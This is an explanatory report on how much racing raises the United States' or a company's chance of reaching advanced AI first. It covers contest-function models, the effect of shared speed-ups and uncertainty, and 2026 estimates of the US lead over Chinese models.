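# How much racing raises a preferred side's chance of reaching advanced AI first

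## What it means to race and to win

The AI race is the competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. The main competitors are the United States and China, along with a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese firm DeepSeek, that compete within and between the two countries. In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, its roadmap for winning a race to global dominance in AI.

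Many people who want one side to win argue that it would be better if that side reached advanced AI before its rivals, that going faster makes this more likely, and that the side should therefore go faster. This report covers only the second claim. It does not address whether the United States would use advanced AI better than China, whether one company would use it better than another, or how much danger haste adds.

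Unlike in a footrace, it is an empirical claim in AI development that racing harder makes a side more likely to win, and the size of the effect matters as much as whether it exists. An extra push might raise a side's chance of reaching advanced AI first from 60% to 90%. Or it might raise that chance from 60% to 61% and bring advanced AI forward by a year for everyone. The push makes the side more likely to win in both cases, but they would justify very different policies.

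### Racing, leads and shared speed

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say an actor is racing when it makes its decisions about frontier AI mainly to speed up its own development and so reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. They define AGI as AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of intellectual work. A firm that releases models quickly because customers pay for them is therefore not racing. They also expect a racing side to try to slow its rivals down. Here, racing means only speeding up one's own development, because denying a rival chips changes the odds in a different way.

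People may race even when speed doesn't benefit them. Katja Grace, who writes the blog World Spirit Sock Puppet, imagines chess champions playing chess fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, so their effort wins them nothing.

A lead is the number of months by which one side would reach a given capability before its rival, which is different from an advantage in resources. The most important resource is compute, the computing power available for training and running AI, and a large advantage in compute can amount to a modest lead. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) that America had about ten times as much compute as China, and that this was worth a lead of one to two years.

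A lead can also disappear quickly. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. Someone who steals the weights gets the result of months of work. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

How much a side extends its lead by speeding up depends on whether its rivals benefit too. Suppose side A would reach advanced AI in 36 months and side B in 42, and A then finds a way to save six months. A's lead grows from six months to 12 if only A benefits, but stays at six if B saves the same time. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any others.

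| Case | A arrives (month) | B arrives (month) | A's lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody speeds up | 36 | 42 | 6 |
| A saves six months, B saves none | 30 | 42 | 12 |
| A saves six months, B saves three | 30 | 39 | 9 |
| A saves six months, B saves six | 30 | 36 | 6 |
| A saves six months, B saves nine | 30 | 33 | 3 |

In every case where A speeds up, advanced AI arrives six months sooner. A's lead doubles in only one of those cases. In the last it halves, because B had been holding back until A's speedup alarmed it. The pass-through is the share of A's gain that B also gets, by responding, copying or stealing. People who argue for racing usually have the second row in mind. How much the extra months raise A's chance of being first depends on how uncertain both arrival dates are.

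### What an estimate has to fix

An estimate of how much racing helps a country win does not apply to a company. If Anthropic speeds up and overtakes OpenAI, Anthropic's chance of winning rises, but America's may not change, because an American company leads either way. A company also competes with nearby companies, which can hire its staff.

Writers disagree even more about the finish line, the level of capability at which being first is supposed to matter. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put it at superintelligence, AI far smarter than any human, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put it at AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, which he thought most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. The White House's summary of its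 *AI Action Plan* instead focuses on having the largest "AI ecosystem", which it says will allow the winner to set global standards. A country could achieve that with the second-best model. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard asked Amodei which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how long it would last.

How much racing helps the preferred side depends on what that side would do otherwise. Much of the rhetoric assumes that it would stop. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President Vance's fear that an America that paused for safety could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The paper itself compares racing with a milder alternative, arguing that without a race policy, ordinary commercial competition would keep development going. Alexander considers an even milder one, the safety bills then under discussion. He estimated that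 they would add 1–2% to the cost of training, so an American developer able to train a model ten times the size of China's best could still train one about 9.8 times the size. Going at full speed may therefore help the leading side a great deal compared with pausing, but hardly at all compared with operating under those bills.

The last question is whether the rival responds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the logic of racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. If neither side races, each scores 3. If only one races, it scores 4 and its rival scores 0. If both race, each scores 2. Only the order of the scores matters. Racing scores higher than restraint in both cases, 4 against 3 and 2 against 0, but this comparison treats the rival's choice as already made. The two philosophers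 object that one side's choice affects the other's, because a country that races convinces its opponent that racing is necessary, while one that holds back makes the opponent substantially less likely to start. They take no position on what to do about an opponent certain to race regardless. Many advocates of speed believe they face such an opponent, so much of the dispute depends on the factual question of whether the rival would race whatever the other side did.

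### Whether AI development has a finish line

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody talks of a GDP race, because no level of GDP ends the contest. They think an AI race could end only if one actor gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate all the others.

Alexander had made a similar case from history in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023). Thomas Edison perhaps won the race for electricity, but he only got rich. The balance of power didn't change, and every developed country now has electricity. Cars and computers followed the same pattern. The atomic bomb was different because a country either had one or did not. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, which left America's enemies with somewhat worse planes. A country two years behind would still have AI, but it would be worse. On this view, being first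 by a few months matters only if there is a threshold after which rivals can never catch up. The only one he could find was AI that improves itself so quickly that a rival's slight lag becomes hopeless overnight.

The threshold might also be a lead of a certain size. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum number the levels of AI capability and observe that racers seem to assume some level N gives dominance over anyone at level N−1. Dominance might instead require being at level 30 while the rival is at 15. In that case, reaching any particular level first is worth little, and what matters is whether a lead can grow that large.

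Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that the AI race has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing. They say the only lasting way to win a military contest in AI would be to use a temporary advantage to cripple the rival permanently, by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research, or credibly threatening to annihilate it. They add that the public should be told if that is the plan.

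Even Anthropic, one of the firmest advocates of an American lead, rejects the word "race". In *2028* (2026), the company urges the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, but it objects that "race" suggests a line after which one side has conclusively won. It expects an unending contest for advantage.

*AI Race* (Prasad and Welch, 2023) separates definite races from indefinite ones. In a definite race, such as a marathon, only the order at the finish line counts. In an indefinite race, a competitor has to stay ahead the whole time, like a hiker chased by a bear who only has to outrun his friend. Prasad and Welch worry that even a brief period of Chinese parity might tempt Beijing to move against Taiwan before the opportunity passed. If they are right, we should estimate the size of the lead month by month, not the chance of reaching one chosen point first.

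A recent case suggests that a lead of months can matter even without a final threshold. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into attacks on its own. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, replying in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), finds some merit in this argument, but he says China's rules on reporting vulnerabilities are ambiguous and is not convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders. His larger objection is that general-purpose technologies usually take decades to change armies, as electricity did, so the country that adopts AI most widely gains more than the one that has it first.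 That objection is weaker if AI soon speeds up AI research itself, a possibility Ding discusses only briefly. The economist Jason Furman expects being first to matter only in some areas, according to Sweet's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026).

Nobody has shown that a decisive threshold exists or ruled one out. We can still estimate each side's chance of winning if we assume a finish line, meaning a capability at which a lead of a few months would matter, and ask who would reach it first. The usual candidate is AI that can do AI research. A reader who doubts that any such line exists can accept the resulting probability and still think that getting there first would bring very little advantage.

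### The main positions

Situational Awareness makes the boldest case for hurrying. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved itself fast enough. He also expected China to steal the key algorithms or the model weights unless American laboratories tightened their security very soon. If that forecast was right, much of any American speed-up would also have sped up China.

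Amodei wrote that companies in democracies need better models than China's for democracies to prevail, and that a temporary lead might become durable once AI helps to build better AI. But he cared most about export controls on chips. He thought there would be two AI powers if China could get millions of chips, and that otherwise only the United States and its allies would have such advanced systems. *America's AI Action Plan* combines speed with export controls, calling for less red tape and faster building at home and tighter chip controls abroad. So the people most often cited for the view that speed helps determine the winner also rely on export controls, and evidence that those controls work doesn't show that racing works.

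The critics make two separate objections, one about the chance of winning and one about the value of winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a racing side gets far ahead, since its racing provokes the rival. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* (2024), accepts that a side can win but doubts that winning achieves much. He finds it highly plausible that the United States would beat China to AGI by a year or two, partly because it is easy to win when only one side is racing. But the loser would then know that AGI is possible, know more and more about how to build it, and have every reason to hurry. He sees little point in having won unless the winner is prepared to sabotage, bomb or buy off its rival during that lead.

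Others hold that a side already well ahead has little to gain from more speed. According to Astral Codex Ten, if America has ten times China's compute, cutting training costs by a percent or two hardly changes the odds, while selling China advanced chips could reduce that advantage to about twofold.

Companies make their own version of the argument, in which a developer that considers itself more careful than its competitors says it has to stay at the frontier. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic calls its own existence a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for safety-focused laboratories to help lead than to leave the field to others. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies the same reasoning to pauses, arguing that if one developer stopped to put safety measures in place while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would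 set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

This version requires less than the national one, since a company can do safety research and influence its industry from second or third place. But the bet depends heavily on the word "regardless", which assumes that Anthropic doesn't affect how fast the other laboratories move. If a strong new model from a careful company spurs its competitors on or shows them what to copy, the company has helped set the pace it says it must match.

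## How to turn a lead into a chance of arriving first

We need a contest function to work out how much a longer lead raises a side's chance of arriving first. This is a formula that turns the sides' efforts or positions into each side's chance of winning. Economists developed such formulas to study firms competing for patents and other prizes, and several recent papers apply them to AI.

A contest function calculates a side's chance of winning from an assumed lead and degree of uncertainty, so the lead has to be estimated some other way. The function is still useful because a month of lead can add four percentage points to that chance or almost nothing, depending on how close the race already is, and people tend to talk as if every month were worth the same.

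### Races decided by effort and luck

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) presents an early model. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) groups it with models by Lee and Wilde (1980) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) in which each firm chooses once how much to invest in research. The investment determines the firm's success rate, which is its constant chance per year of making the discovery.

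Suppose side A has a success rate of 0.3 a year. Its chance of succeeding in any given week is about 0.3/52, or 0.6%, and stays the same from the first year to the tenth. Alone, A would take an average of 1/0.3 years to succeed, or three years and four months. Now add side B, with a rate of 0.2. The chance that either side succeeds in a given week depends on their combined rate, 0.5, so the average wait for the first success is 1/0.5, or two years. The probability that A succeeds first is 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

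The same reasoning works for any number of sides. If side i has rate h_i, it wins with probability h_i divided by the sum of all the rates, and the expected wait is one divided by that sum.

| Case | A's rate | B's rate | A's chance of winning | Average wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 0.3 | 0.2 | 60% | 2 |
| Only A doubles its rate | 0.6 | 0.2 | 75% | 1.25 |
| Only B doubles its rate | 0.3 | 0.4 | 43% | 1.43 |
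| Both double their rates | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 1 |

If A doubles its rate and B's stays the same, A's chance of arriving first rises from 60% to 75%. If B doubles its rate too, A's chance returns to 60%, and the discovery comes a year sooner on average than if neither had sped up. If A alone raises its rate by 10%, its chance rises by 2.3 points and the average wait falls by about six weeks.

A shared speed-up can nevertheless look to A's leaders like progress towards winning. The online study notes *Loury (1979)* (2010) give A's chance of having won by a given date as its share of the total rate, multiplied by the chance that somebody has succeeded by then. With rates of 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B, A has a 38% chance of having won within two years. If both sides double their rates, this rises to 52%. But B's chance also rises, from 25% to 35%. Both increases come from the lower chance that nobody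 has succeeded by then.

The constant success rate is a serious weakness. Doraszelski (2003) calls these models memoryless because the knowledge a firm has gained from past research doesn't affect its current research. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues object in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that such a contest is hardly a race, since "no firm can ever pull ahead". If two laboratories spend the same amount, one that started ten years ago has the same chance of succeeding this week as one that started yesterday. AI developers build on their earlier models, data and code, so a formula that ignores head starts leaves out the advantage that advocates of racing want to extend.

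Fudenberg and his co-authors let a firm's success rate rise with the total time it has spent on research. The firm that starts first then has the better chance at every later date, though the other may still get lucky. In one version of their model, even a tiny head start makes the follower drop out, because it can see that it will never become the favourite and expects to lose money by carrying on.

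That result disappears once research has two stages, because a follower that gets lucky and finishes the first stage early can take the lead, which gives it a reason to stay in the race. Delays in observing a rival have a similar effect, because the follower can catch up before the leader responds. A small lead may therefore almost decide the race or matter little, depending on whether the follower can realistically overtake. For a small lead to be almost decisive, the follower must also quit when racing stops being profitable, and a government that sees AI as a matter of national security might keep going.

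### From months of lead to a probability

A second kind of contest function starts from how far apart the sides are. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use one to study whether a state could rationally accept a moratorium on superintelligence. The leader's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is the gap between the sides, σ is the uncertainty, and e is about 2.718. Economists call this a logistic contest function, after the S-shaped curve it traces. Roussel and colleagues measure Δ as an overall advantage in capability that combines computing power, research progress and GDP. The formula works equally well in months, with Δ as the lead and σ as the spread, the uncertainty in the gap between the two arrival dates. Level sides have a 50% chance each. A lead as large as the spread gives 73%, twice the spread gives 88%, and four times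 gives 98%.

The σ in this formula is smaller than the standard deviation, the more familiar measure of uncertainty. A σ of six months corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11 months. With that σ, the actual gap has a 50% chance of being within about six and a half months of the expected gap.

The benefit of racing depends on how much one more month of lead raises the chance of arriving first. The slope of the curve is P(1−P)/σ, which is greatest when the sides are level and shrinks as one pulls ahead. The following figures show the gain per extra month, in percentage points, for three spreads.

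| Lead (months) | Chance of winning if σ = 6 | Gain if σ = 3 | Gain if σ = 6 | Gain if σ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8.3 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 73% | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 88% | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 24 | 98% | under 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The decline occurs because an extra month changes the winner only if the rival would otherwise have arrived first by less than a month. Such close finishes are common when the sides are level and rare when one is expected to arrive two years before the other.

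A gain of several months also helps less the further ahead a side already is. With a spread of six months, gaining six months raises a side's chance of arriving first from 50% to 73% if it was level, from 88% to 95% if it was 12 months ahead, and by about one percentage point if it was 24 months ahead.

Nobody knows the right spread for AI, and the table shows that it matters. A leader has almost nothing to gain from more speed if the spread is small, but could still lose if it is large. Whatever the spread, though, the formula implies that one more month adds at most about 22/L percentage points for a side that leads by L months. That is less than four points for a lead of six months, less than two for a year, and less than one for two years. So even without knowing the spread, we can rule out large gains from a small push by a side well in front.

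For a side that is behind, each month gained adds more to its chance of arriving first than the one before, until the sides are level. A side 12 months behind has a 12% chance when σ is six months, and gaining one month adds 1.9 points. By this calculation, the case for speed is strongest for a close second or a leader with a close rival, and much weaker for a side with a comfortable lead.

All this assumes that the side in the lead may not arrive first. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) gives reasons to think so. Progress may come from more computing power or from any of several approaches to better algorithms, and a developer can't know in advance which of its bets will pay off. The paper's own contest function has a setting for decisiveness, which controls how much a small advantage in performance improves a side's odds of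 winning. At the highest setting, though, the side with the slightest advantage always wins. This corresponds to σ = 0 in this report, where even a one-day lead guarantees arriving first.

### From effort to months

The benefit of racing depends on how much time extra spending saves, as well as on how much each month saved is worth. Doubling the research budget doesn't halve the time remaining, so a calculation that assumes it does will overstate the benefit of racing.

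*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes a step that converts a lead into a chance of arriving first. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M, models three laboratories during what he calls the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research, and serving customers. A laboratory that puts half of its compute into capabilities research gets through the period in 18 months, while one that puts in a quarter takes 22.1 months.

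Halving the effort therefore delays a laboratory by only about four months, for two reasons. In the model, research has diminishing returns, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. Compute also doubles every six months, so a slower laboratory reaches the later stages with more of it than a faster one would have.

Gan converts a lead in months into odds with the same logistic curve. A one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5, which corresponds to a σ of about 13 months. A laboratory one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of arriving first, compared with a third when all three are level.

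Taken together, the two steps imply that even a large change in a laboratory's effort moves its chance of arriving first by only about six percentage points. If one laboratory cuts research from 50% of its compute to 25% while the others change nothing, its chance falls from 33% to 27%. If it instead raises research to 95% and serves no customers, it arrives about 3.4 months earlier and its chance rises to 39%.

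These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. The prize in Gan's model is commercial leadership, which a laboratory can win without arriving first. Gan also chose the sensitivity of the odds so that competing laboratories in the model would want to put half their compute into research. Nobody has measured how often AI developers with a given head start win. A smaller σ would make the same 3.4 months more valuable, but returns to effort would still diminish.

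### Racing while the rival pauses

Roussel and colleagues instead treat racing as a yes-or-no choice. A state's safety level s is 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races, where 0.85 represents a 15% risk of catastrophe. A racing state gains as much speed as it gives up in safety. The boost is that gain divided by the uncertainty, B = (1−s)/σ.

Let P be a side's chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. If it races while its rival pauses, its chance becomes

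P^R = P / (P + (1−P)e^(−B))

and if it pauses while its rival races, its chance becomes

P^S = P / (P + (1−P)e^B).

The superscripts are labels, not powers. The odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. In these formulas, racing alone multiplies the odds by e^B, and pausing alone divides them by e^B. With σ at 0.1, one of the values the paper uses, B is 1.5 and the odds change by a factor of about 4.5.

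| Choice | Side at parity | Side with a lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race, or both pause | 50% | 88% |
| Only this side races | 82% | 97% |
| Only the rival races | 18% | 62% |

When the two sides are level, racing against a rival that holds back raises a side's chance of arriving first by 32 percentage points. It raises a leader's chance by only nine points, because that chance is already 88%. If both sides race, each has the same chance it started with.

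If the leader pauses alone while its rival races on, its chance of arriving first falls by 26 points, from 88% to 62%. The drop is large because the curve is steep below the leader's current position. The curve is nearly flat above that position, so giving up extra speed would lower the leader's chance only slightly.

The size of these effects depends largely on an assumption. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state trades safety for speed at a fixed rate, which they don't measure. Doubling σ to 0.2, another value they use, halves the boost. A level side's chance then rises to 68%, instead of 82%, if it alone races. The leader's chance starts at 73%, rises to 85% if it alone races, and drops to 56% if it alone pauses.

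Their pause is also milder than the word suggests. It gives the leader a fixed handicap of 1.5σ rather than stopping it. With a spread of six months, that is like losing nine months of a 12-month lead, and the leader still wins 62% of the time. If the leader actually halted for two years while its rival kept going, it would end up 12 months behind, with about a 12% chance of arriving first.

### Uncertainty that both sides share

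The choice of σ is easy to get badly wrong. A one-year lead can matter a lot even though forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive often span decades. Most of the uncertainty in those forecasts is about how hard the problem is, which affects everyone in the race.

Roussel and colleagues come close to confusing uncertainty about whether anyone will succeed with uncertainty about who will. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether and how superintelligence is possible. But in their formula the two sides' chances always add up to 100%, so one side always succeeds, and σ can only represent uncertainty about which one.

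Let X be the date at which advanced AI would arrive given only what affects both sides, such as how much compute it turns out to need. Side A arrives at X + a, where a is the effect of A's own luck on its arrival date. Side B arrives at X + L + b, where L is A's expected lead and b is the effect of B's luck. The gap between them is L + b − a, which doesn't depend on X, so whether X falls in 2028 or 2058 doesn't affect who arrives first.

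A simulation of a race between the United States and China, posted online in 2024, shows the effect of leaving X in. The American date has a 70% chance of coming from a bell curve centred on 2035, with a standard deviation of five years, and a 30% chance of coming from a much wider one centred on 2060. China's date has the same distribution, shifted one year later. The simulation draws the two dates independently and checks which is earlier.

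In the simulation, America's one-year lead gives it only about a 53% chance of winning, because 42% of the runs take one country's date from the early curve and the other's from the late one. In those runs, advanced AI is easy for one country and takes the other roughly 25 years longer, for no particular reason. The gap favors each country about equally often and is so large that a one-year lead hardly affects who wins. The simulation's author noticed that the gaps were too large but had no easy way to fix them.

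A commenter suggested drawing the American date first, then setting China's date one year later, plus or minus a random error with a standard deviation of one year. America then arrives first 84% of the time. Its expected lead and the uncertainty about when AI will arrive are the same as before, and only the uncertainty about the gap has changed.

Treating shared doubt as private doubt also understates the value of more speed in a close race and overstates it for a side far in front. A second year of lead adds about three percentage points in the independent version but nearly 14 in the corrected one, which takes the United States' chance of arriving first to 98%. For a country already four years ahead, another year adds about three points in the independent version and practically nothing in the corrected one.

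Two uncertain arrival dates give a reasonably precise estimate of the gap between them only if the dates are highly correlated. If each date has a standard deviation of five years and the two are uncorrelated, the gap has a standard deviation of about seven years. Reducing that to one year requires a correlation of 0.98.

In the simulation, China is also certain to win if the United States doesn't race. Racing therefore accounts for America's entire chance of winning, which is 53 points in the original version and 84 in the corrected one. But if ordinary commercial competition preserved half of the one-year lead, America's chance without racing would be 69% in the corrected version, and racing would add only 15 points.

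The spread should include some doubt, because we may be wrong about the present lead, or one side may find an important idea, lose its supply of chips or have its work stolen. Such events are more likely when the race has longer to run. If the gap drifts at random from month to month, the spread grows with the square root of the time remaining, so a spread of six months with one year to go would be 12 months with four years to go. A six-month lead would then give a 73% chance of arriving first with one year to go and a 62% chance with four.

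### When every side gains speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of an AI race, is about the danger of a disaster, but it also shows how competitors can run much greater risks without changing who wins. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much safety to give up. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, builds AI first.

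If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team can improve its chance of winning by cutting its safety slightly while the others leave theirs unchanged. But all the teams have this incentive and cut by the same amount, so each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning, the same as if none had cut. For example, if two teams regard losing as no better than disaster, and their capabilities may fall anywhere between 0 and 1, each cuts its safety from 1 to 0.5. The risk of disaster rises from zero to 50%, and each team still wins half the time.

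Knowing more about capabilities doesn't improve a team's chance of winning. If each team knows only its own capability, the most capable team always wins. For example, two teams with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 choose safety levels of 0.4 and 0.3 in equilibrium, and score 0.4 and 0.3. If both had kept to full safety, they would have scored −0.2 and −0.4, and the same team would have won. The most capable team also always wins if everyone knows everyone's capability. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that each firm's chance is still equal when averaged over the capabilities it might have.

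This result depends on the teams being alike in everything except capability. They all mind losing equally, so equally capable teams make equal cuts to safety. A team that cared less about disaster than its rivals could cut more and win more often. The result also assumes that luck plays no part. Emery and colleagues object that it is unrealistic for the smallest advantage to guarantee victory, and with some luck involved, the stronger team would only be the favourite. But luck alone wouldn't turn a shared speed-up into an advantage for one side.

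Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) add market structure to that model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Their firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and a firm that puts more into speed has a better chance of reaching AGI first. Giving every firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward. If the firms are identical, however, each firm's chance of winning stays the same, because the chances are equal and must add up to one.

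As more firms enter the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the university's summary of the work. But each firm's chance of arriving first falls, from 50% to 25% when the number of identical firms rises from two to four. How hard firms race is therefore a misleading measure of the value of racing.

In Gan's example of three laboratories, the takeoff period lasts 18 months when they compete, but would last 69 months under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff. Each laboratory has a one-in-three chance of the prize either way, so competition ends the period more than four years earlier without improving any laboratory's odds. However, a laboratory that slowed down alone would fall behind.

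The effect of an equal speed-up can depend on whether both sides save the same number of months or the same share of their remaining time. Consider again a side that would arrive in 36 months and a rival that would arrive in 42, with a spread of six months, so that the leader's chance is 73%. If both save six months, that chance doesn't change. If both halve their remaining time, they arrive after 18 and 21 months, and the lead shrinks to three months. The leader's chance then falls to 62% if the spread stays at six months, but remains 73% if the spread halves too.

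In the patent-race model, doubling every success rate leaves the odds unchanged because it shrinks the random variation in arrival times along with everything else. In a logistic contest, the modeller has to decide whether that variation shrinks. A shared speed-up could help the leader if it left the six-month lead intact and gave the follower less time for a lucky break. With a spread of three months, the leader's chance would be 88%. So a general acceleration of AI leaves the odds unchanged only if the lead and the spread shrink in the same proportion, or neither changes.

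In most real cases, the rival will share part of the gain but not all of it. With the spread still at six months, a leader that saves six months while its rival saves none raises its chance from 73% to 88%. If the rival saves three months, the leader's chance rises only to 82%, and if the rival saves nine, it drops to 62%.

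## How large the present lead is

Most estimates from the second half of 2026 put the United States two to nine months ahead of China, and the leading American companies within weeks of one another. With a spread of six months, a two-month lead would give the United States a 58% chance of reaching advanced AI first, and a nine-month lead would give it an 82% chance.

Estimates of the lead differ partly because they measure different things. Some measure how many months a rival takes to match a score, and others compare scores on a single date. Some compare stocks of chips, and a few are the judgement of a well-informed person.

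### Scores and months

The research group Epoch AI combines models' results on dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Four of its scores show how different a gap can look when measured in points and in months.

| Model | Company | Release date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
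| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI (China) | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 158.2 |

Kimi K2.6 scored only 4% less than GPT-5.5, which came out three days later. But Gemini 3 Pro had beaten K2.6's score five months earlier, so the small difference in score corresponded to a delay of at least five months. Chinese models took even longer, eight and a half months, to pass GPT-5's score of 150. Both counts are correct, because K2.6's score fell between those of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which came out more than three months apart.

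The 4% gap means little in itself, because the index has no natural zero. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5. Subtracting 100 from every score would turn the 4% gap into 11% without changing the order of the models or the delays.

Converting points into months is safer. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the 6.6-point gap between K2.6 and GPT-5.5 equals nearly six months of progress. That conversion assumes steady progress, though, and a large gap can close quickly. Gemini 3 Pro scored 3.7 points more than GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released five days earlier. That lead equals more than three months of progress at the usual pace, but 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro's release, OpenAI passed it with GPT-5.2.

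Counting months avoids these problems but depends on the accuracy of each score. Epoch's error range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Taken literally, that range means K2.6 could have been more than eight months behind or not behind at all. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because the ranges for most recent models are lopsided in a similar way, which suggests that much of the error affects all of them alike.

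We can't measure how long a Chinese company takes to match an American model until it does. If it hasn't matched the model after five months, the delay is at least five months.

### The United States and China

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. In the first months of 2026, Epoch found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but this comparison leaves out Chinese models whose weights are private.

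The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a longer delay that spring. It tested DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and software engineering, and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models. Two of the nine were held-out tests, whose questions developers can't train on, so the estimate is harder to inflate than one based only on public benchmarks.

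Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead, and that after K3 that lead seemed to have collapsed. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of six to eight months. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that some experts had put the lead at three years or more in 2022 and that it now seemed to be a matter of weeks. Fedasiuk told Chow, "I don’t think anybody truly knows what’s going on".

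The scores suggest that the lead is shorter than before but still longer than a few weeks. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). On Epoch's index, K3 scored 158 to Fable 5's 163, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, a think tank that works on American competitiveness. GPT-5.5 had reached 158 in April, so K3 was a little under three months behind on that index.

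On hacking, K3 did much worse. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 got to step 17 on average, while the most capable American models got to between steps 28 and 29. In a separate test of 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, the best American models took full control in 20 cases on average, while K3 did so in none.

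GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese model from Z.ai, shows the same pattern. It topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks by itself. CAISI (2026) judged that it was probably the best open-weight model at its release but still behind the American frontier. The size of the lead therefore depends on the skill, and it is longer for hacking than for general question-answering.

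The Associated Press reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026) that China was closing the gap, and quoted a researcher who called it "narrow and fragile". But it also reported that K3 had fallen from third in July to ninth by September in the ranking of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, as American companies released newer ones. The lead will therefore look shorter if it is measured just after a Chinese release rather than just before.

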